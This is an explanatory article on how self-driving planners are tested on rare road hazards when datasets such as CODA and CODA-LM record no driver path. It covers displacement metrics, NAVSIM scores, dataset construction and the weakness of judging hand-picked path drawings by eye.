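# Testing self-driving planners on rare road hazards when no correct path is recorded

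## How driving planners are normally scored, and what is lost without a recorded path

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car should go next, given what its sensors pick up. In older designs, it works on the output of separate modules that detect objects and predict how they will move. In end-to-end designs, one learned model turns camera images into driving decisions, and "planner" means the whole model. Researchers usually score a planner by comparing its output with a recording of how someone drove through the same scene. This comparison is impossible with some image collections of rare road hazards, including CODA and its captioned extension CODA-LM, because they do not record what the driver did next.

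### Paths and trajectories

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar (laser range measurements), radar, the car's own motion, maps and route commands among a planner's possible inputs. Some planners output steering and throttle commands directly. Most now output a series of future positions, which engineers can check against lanes, obstacles and comfort limits before a controller turns them into steering. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, Waymo's collection of rare driving situations. The planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a command to go straight, left or right. It must return the car's positions over the next five seconds.

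Such a series is a trajectory, because each position has a time attached. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, also includes the car's heading at each point. A path is only the line on the ground, without times. *LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to write out 20 points in the coordinates of the camera image. Joined together, the points form a path, but they don't specify how fast the car would drive along it or whether it would stop at the end.

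### Distance from the recorded drive

The commonest scores are two distances between the planner's trajectory and the recorded one, which researchers call the ground truth. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. In the form that *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives:

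$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert_2$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded position at step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position, and $T$ is the number of steps. Suppose a driver went straight ahead at 5 m/s, while one planner proposes drifting left and another proposes braking. Each position gives the distance ahead of the car, then the distance to its left, in meters.

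| Time | Recorded | Drifting plan | Distance | Braking plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | (7, 0) | 3 |
| 3 s | (15, 0) | (15, 2) | 2 | (9, 0) | 6 |
| 4 s | (20, 0) | (20, 3) | 3 | (10, 0) | 10 |

Drifting scores much better than braking, with an ADE of 1.5 m and an FDE of 3 m, compared with 5 m and 10 m for braking. Yet the drifting car ends up most of a lane's width to the left, perhaps facing oncoming traffic. The braking car stays on the line that the driver took, so comparing the paths while ignoring timing would show no error.

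Oh computes the same two errors between points in the image and reports them as percentages of the image size. Those percentages can't be converted to meters by a fixed factor, because a pixel near the horizon covers far more road than one near the bumper.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

ADE and FDE are open-loop metrics. The planner receives one recorded moment and returns one trajectory, which the tester scores without moving the car. In a closed-loop test the car moves, usually in a simulator, and the planner's choices change what its cameras show next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-loop tests don't measure how well a planner recovers from its own errors, because every plan starts from a good driver's position. A real car drifts off the good driver's line, its next plan has to start from there, and small errors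 compound. Closed-loop simulation, however, is slow because each step depends on the one before, and artists and engineers build most simulators by hand, which limits how realistic and varied the scenes look.

NAVSIM is a compromise in which the planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simple vehicle model then follows that trajectory across a bird's-eye map while the other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the car. *S2Planner* (2026) describes the score as measuring one proposed trajectory against a fixed future, not long-horizon closed-loop behavior.

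That score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

The two factors in front are penalties, and the fraction is a weighted average. Cao and colleagues use an extended version, EPDMS, with nine parts.

| Part | What it checks | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | The car hits nothing through its own fault | Factor | Factor |
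| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | The car stays on the road surface | Factor | Factor |
| Driving direction compliance (DDC) | The car does not drive against traffic | – | Factor |
| Traffic light compliance (TLC) | The car obeys signals | – | Factor |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance gained, relative to an estimated safe maximum | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Safety margin if the car kept its speed and heading | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
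| Lane keeping (LK) | The car keeps to its lane | – | Weight 2 |
| Comfort (C) | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | Weight 2 | Two parts (HC and EC), weight 2 each |

A collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist sets the PDMS to zero. A collision with a static object only halves it, so a plan that runs into debris can still score up to 0.5. This difference matters more for the hazards in CODA than for ordinary traffic.

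PDMS does not measure distance to the recorded drive, so it might be usable where no drive exists, but it needs a map and labels for the current and future positions of everything the car might hit. Xu and colleagues call this impractical for many rare hazards, such as a flock of birds. They also object to the penalties for leaving the road and for discomfort, because a car in an emergency may be right to put two wheels off the road, and comfort should matter little at that moment.

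EPDMS depends on the recording even more directly. Cao and colleagues cancel a penalty whenever the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. If the driver crossed into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, a planner may do so too. This exemption is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the driver did.

### Out-of-distribution, corner case, long tail

Papers on rare hazards often use these terms as if they were interchangeable. Each has a different reference point.

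A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a particular model if it differs in kind from the data that model was trained on. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines this as having a probability close to zero under the distribution of the training data. Retraining can therefore change whether a situation is OOD. Once engineers add fog to the training set, for example, fog is no longer OOD for the new model, though the road is still just as hard to see.

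A corner case is a rare or unusual situation or object, regardless of the model. Schmidt and colleagues prefer a definition that also depends on the training data. They point out that a published taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, even though the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. The first definition is still more practical for describing a dataset, because a dataset isn't tied to a particular model.

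Long-tail scenarios are defined by how rarely they occur, and they need not be dangerous. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic filter over 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving and kept 0.1 percent; human reviewers then rejected 70 percent of that, which left about 0.03 percent. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents the KITScenes LongTail dataset, counts night driving as long-tail data because 88 percent of the scenarios took place by day, and it includes overtaking and lane changes for a similar reason. An elk on the road is a corner case anywhere, but whether it is long-tail depends on the data. It is rare in a city fleet's logs and may not be rare in the training data of a model trained on Swedish forest roads.

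The mixing affects what a test can show. Oh introduces ROADWork, a dataset of construction zones, under the heading "In-Domain Dataset" and in the next sentence calls it an "OOD benchmark". The scenes are corner cases, but they are no longer out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on thousands of them. Oh then uses CODA-LM as the out-of-domain test, but CODA-LM also includes road construction, so some of its images may be close to the training data.

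Researchers have also sorted corner cases by type. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, use five levels, which they order by how hard the case is to detect:

- **Pixel:** the image itself is faulty, through dead pixels, dirt on the windshield or glare from a low sun.
- **Domain:** the whole appearance of the world shifts, as with heavy snow or a first drive in Britain, where traffic keeps left.
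- **Object:** something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- **Scene:** familiar things turn up in an odd place (a tree lying on the road) or in odd numbers (a demonstration).
- **Scenario:** the difficulty shows only over time, as when a person steps out from behind a parked trailer.

Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to radar and lidar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) and grouped its levels into layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarizes these layers. The sensor layer covers faults such as dead pixels, the content layer ranges from domain shifts to scenes, and the temporal layer covers scenarios. A separate method layer covers failures that come from the model, such as those caused by gaps in its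 training data. These failures are close to what OOD means, so Heidecker's scheme already includes both ideas and keeps them separate.

Both taxonomies serve perception, which means detecting and recognizing what is there. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExceptionDrive* that they fall short for planning. A vehicle has the same level in the taxonomy wherever it stands, but a planner may need to stop if it blocks the lane, yield if it is in an intersection, or pass carefully if there is room beside it.

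### What goes missing with the recorded drive

Without a recorded drive, nobody can compute ADE or FDE or rank planners by how closely they imitate a driver. Neither metric can be used as a training signal either. Oh rewarded the model for low ADE and FDE on ROADWork, which has trajectories. On CODA-LM, which has none, Oh had to check instead whether the drawn path enters the labeled boxes around objects.

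A recorded drive also shows that someone got through the scene. NAVSIM removed every scene in which the human trajectory scored below 0.8, partly to ensure that each remaining scene has an acceptable solution. A photograph of debris across both lanes does not guarantee that one exists.

Human raters also have less information without a recording of the drive. Waymo's labelers watched the whole 20-second clip and picked the moment when the car had begun to respond. They then scored candidate trajectories on a display that showed how the other road users moved next. A rater judging a trajectory drawn on a single photograph has to guess the car's speed and how everyone else will move.

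Even a recorded path would not settle which plan is right. Guan and colleagues write that a logged trajectory is "not a universal optimum". It shows what one driver did on one occasion. At a turn across traffic, for example, waiting, creeping forward and going may all be defensible. Because more than one choice can be defensible, matching a single expert trajectory cannot conclusively measure decisions in long-tail scenes, according to *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026). A hazard in the road tends to widen the choice further, and Luo and colleagues accept slowing, stopping, yielding or driving around it, depending on the constraints of the scene.

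Recorded drivers also break rules. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers 483 test samples from the KITScenes Multimodal dataset, the recorded car never touched an obstacle, but over three seconds it complied with the map in only 91.5 percent of the samples. The driver is not always a person, either. Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes recordings of production cars driving themselves, and reports as part of a safety evaluation that a planning model predicts those drives with an ADE of 1.4 m. This figure measures how well one machine predicts another, and it could be low even if both drive badly.

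A test on CODA has no recorded path to compare a plan with, though such a comparison only partly shows whether a plan is good. Anyone designing a substitute has to specify which responses are acceptable, a decision that users of average displacement error (ADE) can skip.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists, who measure things that nobody can observe directly, judge such substitutes by their reliability and validity. Reliability means that repeated or independent judgments of the same case agree, as when two raters give a trajectory the same score or an AI judge gives it the same score twice. Validity means that the score measures what its users say it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient" because a benchmark can return the same number every time and still miss much of what it is meant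 to measure. A program that counts how often a path crosses labeled boxes will give the same count on every run, but that alone does not show that the count is related to safety.

The general term for that connection is construct validity. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), define it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, which here is safe driving in rare situations. ADE measures that poorly in the worked example above, where it ranks the plan that may end in oncoming traffic above the plan that brakes.

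Content validity depends on whether the test cases cover the hazards that matter or mainly those that were easy to collect. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 27 percent relied at least partly on convenience sampling. Driving datasets have a similar problem. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a long-tail collection of 20,000 clips in which work zones and roadwork take up a large share, and it warns that the mix does not reflect how often such events occur. An average score over those clips therefore weights roadwork by its share of the dataset, not by how often drivers encounter it.

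Finally, predictive validity is the extent to which a score forecasts later performance, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as performance in real deployment. For a planner, that means driving on real roads. Few researchers can run such trials, so most test whether the score predicts performance in closed-loop simulation instead. Even in simulation, a small distance from the human path can mislead. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that when the planner VaVAM drove in the HUGSIM simulator, its plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m) than in those it completed (2.0 m).

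## The hazard datasets and why they record no path

CODA tests whether object detectors, the programs that find things in camera images and draw boxes around them, notice unusual things on the road. The test needs only images and correct boxes, so the dataset doesn't include what the driver did next.

### Building CODA

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 "scenes", each a single camera image, chosen from three driving datasets that together hold more than a million. KITTI supplied 309 scenes from Germany, nuScenes 134 from Singapore, and ONCE 1,057 from Chinese cities.

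To count as a corner case, an object had to block a path the car might take, or be about to block one. It also had to be unfamiliar, either because common driving datasets don't label that kind of object or because it was an odd example of a kind they do label. The labelers therefore had a path in mind when they judged each object, but they didn't draw it.

ONCE was too large to look through by hand, so a program filtered the images first. It deleted the lidar points at ground level and grouped the rest into objects by the angles between neighboring points. It then drew a box around each object in the camera image. It dropped boxes that lay mostly over background, such as buildings, fences and vegetation, and boxes that an ordinary detector had already recognized as a car, a pedestrian or another common object. About 10 percent of the images remained, and people picked the final 1,057 from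 those, roughly 0.1 percent of ONCE. For the two smaller datasets, people started from objects that the original labelers had marked as uncommon.

These filters affect which hazards the set contains. The program was unlikely to propose potholes or oil spills, because they have no points above the ground, and it may have discarded fallen trees as vegetation. It also discarded anything the existing detector could recognize, which made the ONCE images especially hard for detectors of that period.

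The resulting dataset has 5,937 labeled corner-case objects, about four per image, in 34 classes that include dogs and strollers. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. Three quarters of the images show clear weather, and 9 percent were taken at night.

### Detection in 2022 and since

Li and colleagues measured average recall, the share of labeled objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box fits the object. They avoided precision, which falls with false alarms, because CODA labels only the hazards, so a correct box around a car parked off the road would have counted as a false alarm.

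The best result was 12.8 percent, from a detector called RetinaNet trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. The same detector reached 40.4 percent on BDD100K's own images. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because more than 90 percent of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the common list, which Li and colleagues call "inherently undetectable" for a detector that has learned only the common ones. Recall also fell by more than 21 percentage points on average for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and this drop is more informative because those classes were familiar.

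The 12.8 percent figure is out of date. Many newer detectors are open-vocabulary, which means they look for whatever object the user names in words. Recent scores on the same 1,500 images are hard to find, so current performance has to be inferred from similar tests. *CODE* (2026) reports finding 86.0 percent of the objects from unknown classes in a benchmark of everyday photographs, compared with 24.6 percent for the earlier method OrthogonalDet. This large improvement was not measured on road hazards.

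Work-zone hazards are closer to those in CODA. *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, on cones, arrow boards, work vehicles and similar objects. Its average precision rose from 6.6 to 37.9 after fine-tuning on images of such objects. Neither number can be compared with the 12.8 percent, which is average recall, a different measure. The increase suggests that much of the difficulty was a lack of training examples. If so, detectors can learn CODA's more common hazards without getting better at handling unexpected ones.

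### From boxes to text

According to CODA's *Data Usage* page, a larger version, CODA2022, has 9,768 images in 43 categories. The images come from ONCE and SODA10M, another Chinese collection. They include the original set's 1,057 ONCE images but not its KITTI or nuScenes images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, added text to these 9,768 images and called the result CODA-LM. They set aside 4,884 images for training, 4,384 for validation and 500 for testing. A model faces three tasks:

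- **General perception:** describe everything in the image that matters for driving and explain why it matters.
- **Regional perception:** do the same for one object, which a red rectangle marks.
- **Driving suggestions:** advise the car what to do, for instance to stop for the red light and watch the white sedan on the right.

GPT-4V, a VLM from OpenAI, drafted the reference answers. When asked for a plain description, it tended to skip small obstacles or name an object without explaining its effect on the car. Chen and colleagues therefore had it fill in a form, category by category, and then turn the form into prose. For the driving suggestions, it received the image and the revised answers to the other two tasks. People checked and corrected the drafts.

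The reference suggestion for an image is therefore an edited opinion about a photograph rather than a record of what the driver did, which may have been different. Many different trajectories would also satisfy the advice to slow down and pass carefully on the left. Chen and colleagues could still use these suggestions because they were scoring text, with another language model as the judge.

### What a single labeled image leaves out

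For each image, CODA's annotation file gives the size, a day or night tag and a weather tag. For each labeled object, it gives a bounding box and a category, and marks whether the object is a corner case. A planner normally receives much more than this.

**Speed and camera calibration.** Suppose a mattress lies in the lane. A car at 30 km/h that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², stops in about 6 m. At 60 km/h it needs about 23 m, even ignoring reaction time. Whether braking is enough depends on the car's speed and on the distance to the mattress, and the image alone gives neither. On flat ground, with a level camera, the distance $Z$ is

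$$Z=\frac{f\,h}{\Delta v}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $h$ is its height above the road, and $\Delta v$ is how many pixels below the horizon the mattress touches the ground. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a mattress 100 pixels below the horizon, the distance is 15 m if the camera sits 1.5 m up in a car and 25 m if it sits 2.5 m up in a truck. At 60 km/h, one of these vehicles can stop in time and the other can't. A model can guess at calibration from the known size of cars or lane markings, but the guess adds an error that nobody can check against CODA's labels.

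A single frame contains no motion history, so it doesn't show whether the car was already braking or changing lanes. A swerve to the left is a different maneuver for a car drifting right than for one already moving left.

Cones across the left-turn lane matter to a car turning left but hardly affect one going straight. Without a route command, a tester doesn't know which way the car should go and can't call either path wrong.

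The right plan can depend on what other people on the road do next. *Supplemental Material for ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows a sequence in which a road worker holds up a "STOP" sign, a truck comes through, and the worker turns the sign to "SLOW". The objects are the same throughout, but the right plan changes from waiting to going within seconds. An image from the middle of the sequence would not show how long to wait.

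Someone drove through each of these scenes, and for some of them a record of the drive still exists. The CODA release gives the nuScenes identifiers of its 134 nuScenes images, so a researcher could look up the surrounding recordings, which include the car's movement. But CODA2022 doesn't include those images, so the identifiers don't help anyone who tests a planner on CODA-LM.

### Made for seeing, borrowed for planning

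Most older hazard sets also test perception. Lost and Found has small objects deliberately placed on the road. StreetHazards uses computer graphics to put strange objects into simulated streets. SegmentMeIfYouCan has a few hundred real photographs in which a model must mark the pixels of anything unusual. Each has a clear right answer, because the object is either there or not. SegmentMeIfYouCan has too few photographs to cover many hazards, and the scenes in StreetHazards don't look quite real, so CODA's combination of real roads and many classes appealed to researchers. Ghosh and colleagues complain that CODA, SegmentMeIfYouCan and similar sets deal almost only with recognition and leave out navigation.

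Researchers moved toward planning when vision-language models arrived. One model could now both describe a hazard and write out coordinates, so it was natural to ask it for a path through the same images. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) describes a 2024 workshop on corner cases that had perception and comprehension in its title, but its topics already included end-to-end driving systems. A year later Oh used CODA-LM to test LaViPlan, with a prompt that asks for a path "given only the image". The makers of CODA-LM had not collected correct paths to compare the model's answers with.

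### ROADWork, which does have paths

ROADWork covers about 5,000 work zones, mostly in 18 US cities. It has 9,650 labeled images and another 129,017 images that come with a path. Ghosh and colleagues collected part of the dataset by driving around Pittsburgh with a phone. For much of the rest, they searched 45 million frames of road-inspection video, filmed by phones behind windshields, and kept 5,078 frames.

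The phones had recorded video and rough GPS positions, but no precise path. Ghosh and colleagues recovered it afterward, in several steps:

1. They cut a 30-second clip around each work zone and kept five frames per second.
2. They used the rough GPS position to fetch Google Street View images of the same place, whose positions Google knows accurately.
3. Software matched features such as building corners across all the images and worked out where the camera must have been for each frame. The Street View images fixed the scale, so that distances came out in meters.
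4. They projected the camera positions down onto the estimated road surface and then back into the image, where they appear as a line on the road ahead.
5. They kept the longest stretch that lay on the road and placed 20 evenly spaced points along it.

People then checked the labeled images. The procedure requires video and the phone's calibration, so it cannot work on a single CODA image.

The last step discards the time of each recovered position, so ROADWork supplies paths rather than trajectories. A driver who waited two minutes for the worker's sign would leave the same 20 points as one who drove straight through.

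Ghosh and colleagues knew the camera's calibration, so they could measure errors as angles from the camera, which are easier to interpret than pixels. At 30 m, half a degree is about 26 cm to the side. They trained a path predictor on the image and the opening stretch of each drive. When the predictor had help from a model trained to recognize work-zone objects, 75.3 percent of its paths fell within half a degree of the real one, compared with 67.2 percent when the helper model had been trained only on ordinary street scenes. The predictor still failed where work blocked most of the road. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset doesn't contain every path a car could have taken.

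### Is CODA-LM out-of-distribution?

Oh's out-of-domain test and the 5,430 ROADWork images used for fine-tuning both include roadworks. The two sets probably share no images, since ROADWork is mostly American and the test draws on Chinese collections, but the hazards they share are common in both. Cones are the most frequently labeled object in ROADWork, with 20,261 instances, and cones and barriers are the most common corner cases in the original CODA.

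Schmidt and colleagues separate semantic corner cases, which involve an unfamiliar kind of object, from covariate ones, in which familiar content looks different because of the weather, the place or the camera. LaViPlan was fine-tuned on American work zones, so a dog on the road is a semantic corner case for it, while a cone in a Shanghai work zone is at most a covariate one.

Covariate shift can still matter. A detector that Ghosh and colleagues trained only on Pittsburgh gained 7.4 points of average precision when they added training data from the other cities, so work zones differ enough within the US to cause errors. But one of their US-trained detectors also found work zones in photographs from Europe and Asia. A single score over all of CODA-LM combines results on the dogs and the cones, so it could rise even if a model improved only on the cones.

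It is harder to judge whether LaViPlan's pretraining included the CODA2022 images, because LaViPlan starts from Qwen2-VL, a general model released in 2024 whose makers have not published a full list of its training images. The CODA website dates the images' release to August 2022, early enough for a web crawl to have collected them, though that doesn't show that one did. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* names leaked test data as one reason why a benchmark can fail to measure anything conclusively, and nobody outside the company that made Qwen2-VL can rule out a leak here.

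Even if the model wasn't trained on these images, its training data probably included many of the objects. *CODE* raises this problem for multimodal models in general, whose pretraining data may include a benchmark's categories. CODA's labeling process suggests that the problem applies to its objects too. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an early vision-language model, to suggest labels for the objects, and Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V describe them. People corrected both models' output, but neither method would have saved much work if such models had recognized few of the objects. CODA's "novel" classes are novel relative to the short list that driving detectors learned in 2022 (pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles), but they may not be novel to a model trained on a large part of the web.

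One fair defense of the label is that recognizing a stroller is different from steering around one. Web photographs rarely come with driving paths, so planning may be new to the model even when every object is familiar. The label is then a claim about the fine-tuning data and should be described that way in a paper.

To establish that a test set is out-of-distribution for its planner, a paper would have to report at least the following:

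- **Training sources.** These include the base model's data and cutoff date as well as the fine-tuning set. Where the base model's data is secret, the paper should call the overlap unknown.
- **A search for near-copies.** For CODA-LM this should extend to SODA10M and ONCE, because a model may have trained on another frame from the same drive.
- **Counts and scores by hazard.** If a planner does well on cones, with thousands of training examples, and badly on animals, with none, the average conceals the result that matters.
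- **The same score on both sets.** Oh scored the two sets differently, so the results can't show how much performance fell. ROADWork has labeled objects too, and counting how often paths touch them on both sets would have allowed a comparison.

Software that flags unusual images is of limited help. Schmidt and colleagues report that their detector for covariate cases almost always ranks a shifted image above a normal one, with a score above 99 percent where chance is 50. A detector this sensitive might separate CODA-LM from ROADWork by the camera alone, which would show that the images differ but not whether the hazards do. New photographs taken after the base model's cutoff date would at least rule out copied images, but they would have to show something other than more cones.

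## Judging drawn paths by eye

Without a recorded drive, the simplest test is to draw the planner's path on the photograph and look at it. To test LaViPlan on CODA-LM, Oh compared such drawings from before and after reinforcement learning, and concluded from them that the training had made the model more robust to unfamiliar hazards.

### How LaViPlan learned to draw paths

LaViPlan is a small vision-language model, with 2 billion parameters. It outputs some reasoning along with the 20 points of its path.

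Oh trained it on ROADWork in two phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the recorded paths on 4,344 images. Before this phase, its points were off by an average of about 52 percent of the image size, which is useless for driving. Afterward, the error was between 4 and 6 percent.

The second phase was reinforcement learning on another 1,086 images. For each image, the model generated four answers, and a program computed their ADE and FDE against the recorded path. Training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), requires varied answers, so Oh increased the randomness of the model's output. The average error fell from 4.5 to 3.6 percent on an easy validation set and from 5.7 to 4.8 percent on a hard one. Oh built both sets by measuring how much each path varies from side to side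 in the image, so the scenes in the hard set are not necessarily more dangerous.

In both training phases, LaViPlan learned only to imitate people who had driven through American work zones. The training did not penalize paths for hitting obstacles. If LaViPlan avoids obstacles on CODA-LM, it must have learned to do so through imitation.

### What Oh saw on CODA-LM

Oh gave the same CODA-LM images to the supervised model and to the one also trained with reinforcement learning. The scenes include construction zones, rain, poor light, obstacles and "unexpected pedestrian behavior". Oh drew each model's 20 points as a line on the image. The figure shows the supervised model's lines in the top row and the other model's in the bottom row. Oh then compared the rows for plausibility, safety and contextual awareness.

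Oh found that the supervised model often drew straight or risky paths when there was roadwork or a blocked lane. After reinforcement learning, the paths looked smoother and safer and often curved around cones, barriers and vehicles. Oh took this as evidence that the model can generalize to unfamiliar situations. In the caption, Oh also calls the new paths "more accurate", but had no correct paths to compare them with.

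Another possible explanation for the curves is that the model learned to draw curved paths more often, which would also look like steering around cones. Oh controlled how many winding paths went into the reinforcement learning, and found that results on ROADWork improved as the share of hard examples rose to 40 percent. To rule out this explanation, Oh would have needed to show what the model draws on similar roads with nothing in the way.

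The LaViPlan paper went through at least four versions between July 18 and August 21, 2025. In what appears to be an earlier version, the pictures are in the main text and the appendix has no procedure for scoring paths on CODA-LM. Another version moves the pictures to an appendix and adds a numeric safety score based on labeled obstacles. The pictures therefore seem to have been the only evidence about LaViPlan's CODA-LM paths at first. The score doesn't simply confirm the pictures, because the training mix that did best on ROADWork scored 0.45 on CODA-LM, below the supervised model's 0.60. Oh doesn't state which mix produced the displayed paths.

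### Displayed examples in other papers

Other planner papers also display examples of unfamiliar scenes, but they differ in how much they conclude from them.

*EMMA* (2024), which describes a Waymo planner built on Google's Gemini model, comes closest to Oh's use of pictures. It shows 12 examples, four of them with rare or unseen objects or animals, and concludes that the planner attends to things outside its fine-tuning categories, such as squirrels, and "consistently adjusts trajectories to avoid obstacles, debris and blocked lanes". The discussion gives no rule for choosing the examples and no count of failures, and a dozen displayed scenes can't support a claim about frequency such as "consistently". The lack of a correct path was less of an obstacle for Waymo than for Oh, because Waymo had recordings of drives and used them to measure distance errors on its ordinary benchmarks.

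In *SUV*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) show their planner on two private clips from a source outside its training data, as examples of zero-shot transfer. They draw the human driver's trajectory beside the planner's and report ADEs of 0.08 m and 0.15 m. They also draw the trajectory of a car that keeps its speed, which helps readers see how hard the scene was. They call the clips "qualitative examples" and don't present them as hazards.

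Their results on the NAVSIM benchmark show why two clips are weak evidence of how well a planner drives. The planner averaged 91.0 out of 100 over 12,146 scenes, with a standard deviation of 18.2. Because no scene can score above 100, a spread that wide means some scenes scored far below the average. Someone who looked at only two scenes could easily miss them.

*PlanWAM* (2026) shows two simulated drives from each of four datasets its planner was not trained on. Each drive covers six consecutive planning steps, so a reader can see whether the plan stays stable as the car moves. LaViPlan's single images can't show this. PlanWAM's quantitative conclusions come from separate measurements.

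*S2Planner* is even more cautious. It calls its selected pictures "illustrative" and says they don't establish, among other things, that the planner avoids collisions, anticipates other road users or drives comfortably.

### Why the pictures are weak evidence

The most serious problem is that authors choose what to display. *TrajWAM* (2026) reports both selected examples and complete results, so readers can measure the effect. It shows three simulated drives, labeled as selected, in which the rival planner DeepSight crashes or gets stuck and TrajWAM finishes the route. On all 220 routes of the benchmark, TrajWAM succeeded 75.45 percent of the time, so it failed on 54. A reader who saw only the three drives could not tell that TrajWAM fails on about one route in four. Even if the three routes had been chosen at random, TrajWAM would have succeeded on all of them about 43 percent of the time.

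When judging the lines, Oh also knew which model had drawn each one. People tend to see what they expect, and a developer who has just added a training phase expects it to help. The same curve toward the edge of the road can look like caution in the new model and like an error in the old one.

Oh also didn't write down what would count as plausible, safe or aware of context. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) does give written criteria. It adds a hazard to a scene and checks whether the planner's trajectory changes in a physically meaningful way, for instance by braking, yielding or steering away, compared with its plan for the same scene without the hazard. Partial credit doesn't count as success, partly because a slight deviation often can't be attributed to the hazard with confidence. That rule would have caught a model that draws bent paths in every scene, with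 or without a hazard.

There is no count of failures either. The risky paths that Oh describes all come from the supervised model, and a reader can't tell how often the other model produced bad ones. Yuan and colleagues at least show a weaker result from their own planner, which follows the human route through dense traffic but advances less.

Finally, Oh is the paper's only author and mentions no other judge. With a second judge, Oh could have reported how often the two agreed about the same pictures. Waymo's research for *EMMA* suggests that they might sometimes have disagreed. Researchers showed people pictures and asked whether a lane was temporarily blocked, allowing "unsure" as an answer. A fine-tuned model did better than the people when the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, but worse when they left those pictures out. People must have been unsure often enough to reverse the result,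 even though the question was much simpler than whether a path is safe.

### Plausible paths can be unsafe, and odd ones safe

Even a careful judge can't see speed in a drawn line. Suppose the line shifts 3 m to the left over the next 15 m to get around a stopped truck. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate for the first half of the maneuver and slows its sideways motion at the same rate for the second half, the acceleration it needs is

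$$a=\frac{4d}{t^2}$$

where $d$ is the sideways shift and $t$ is the time the car takes to cover the 15 m. At 20 km/h that is 2.7 seconds and the car needs 1.6 m/s², which is easy. At 60 km/h it has 0.9 seconds and needs 14.8 m/s², more than ordinary tires can provide on dry asphalt. The same smooth curve is a sensible maneuver in one case and physically impossible in the other.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a vehicle blocks the road completely. The RoG-DAgger planner slows down and stops, while another planner, SimLingo, often keeps its speed and hits the vehicle. Both could be following the same line up to the point of impact.

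A drawn line also doesn't show the car's width. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the line passes a cone 30 m ahead with 20 pixels to spare, the gap looks clear on the image but is only 0.6 m on the road. A car 1.8 m wide extends 0.9 m to either side of its center line, so it would hit the cone.

Safe paths can look wrong for similar reasons. A line that heads straight for a dog may be right if the car is braking and the dog is already leaving the road. A line that stops short in the middle of a lane looks unfinished, but it may be the correct response to a blocked road. A line straight through a plastic bag may be safer than a swerve into the next lane. Oh criticized the supervised model for drawing straight paths without enough "deviation or caution". But a car can drive straight and still be cautious by slowing down, which LaViPlan's paths can't show.

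### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a planner fails on a fraction $p$ of some large collection of images. If a tester draws $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Random cases, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
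|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

A planner that fails more than a third of the time could therefore still produce six flawless pictures. The last row matches the size of CODA-LM's test set, so enough images already exist to test a much stronger claim.

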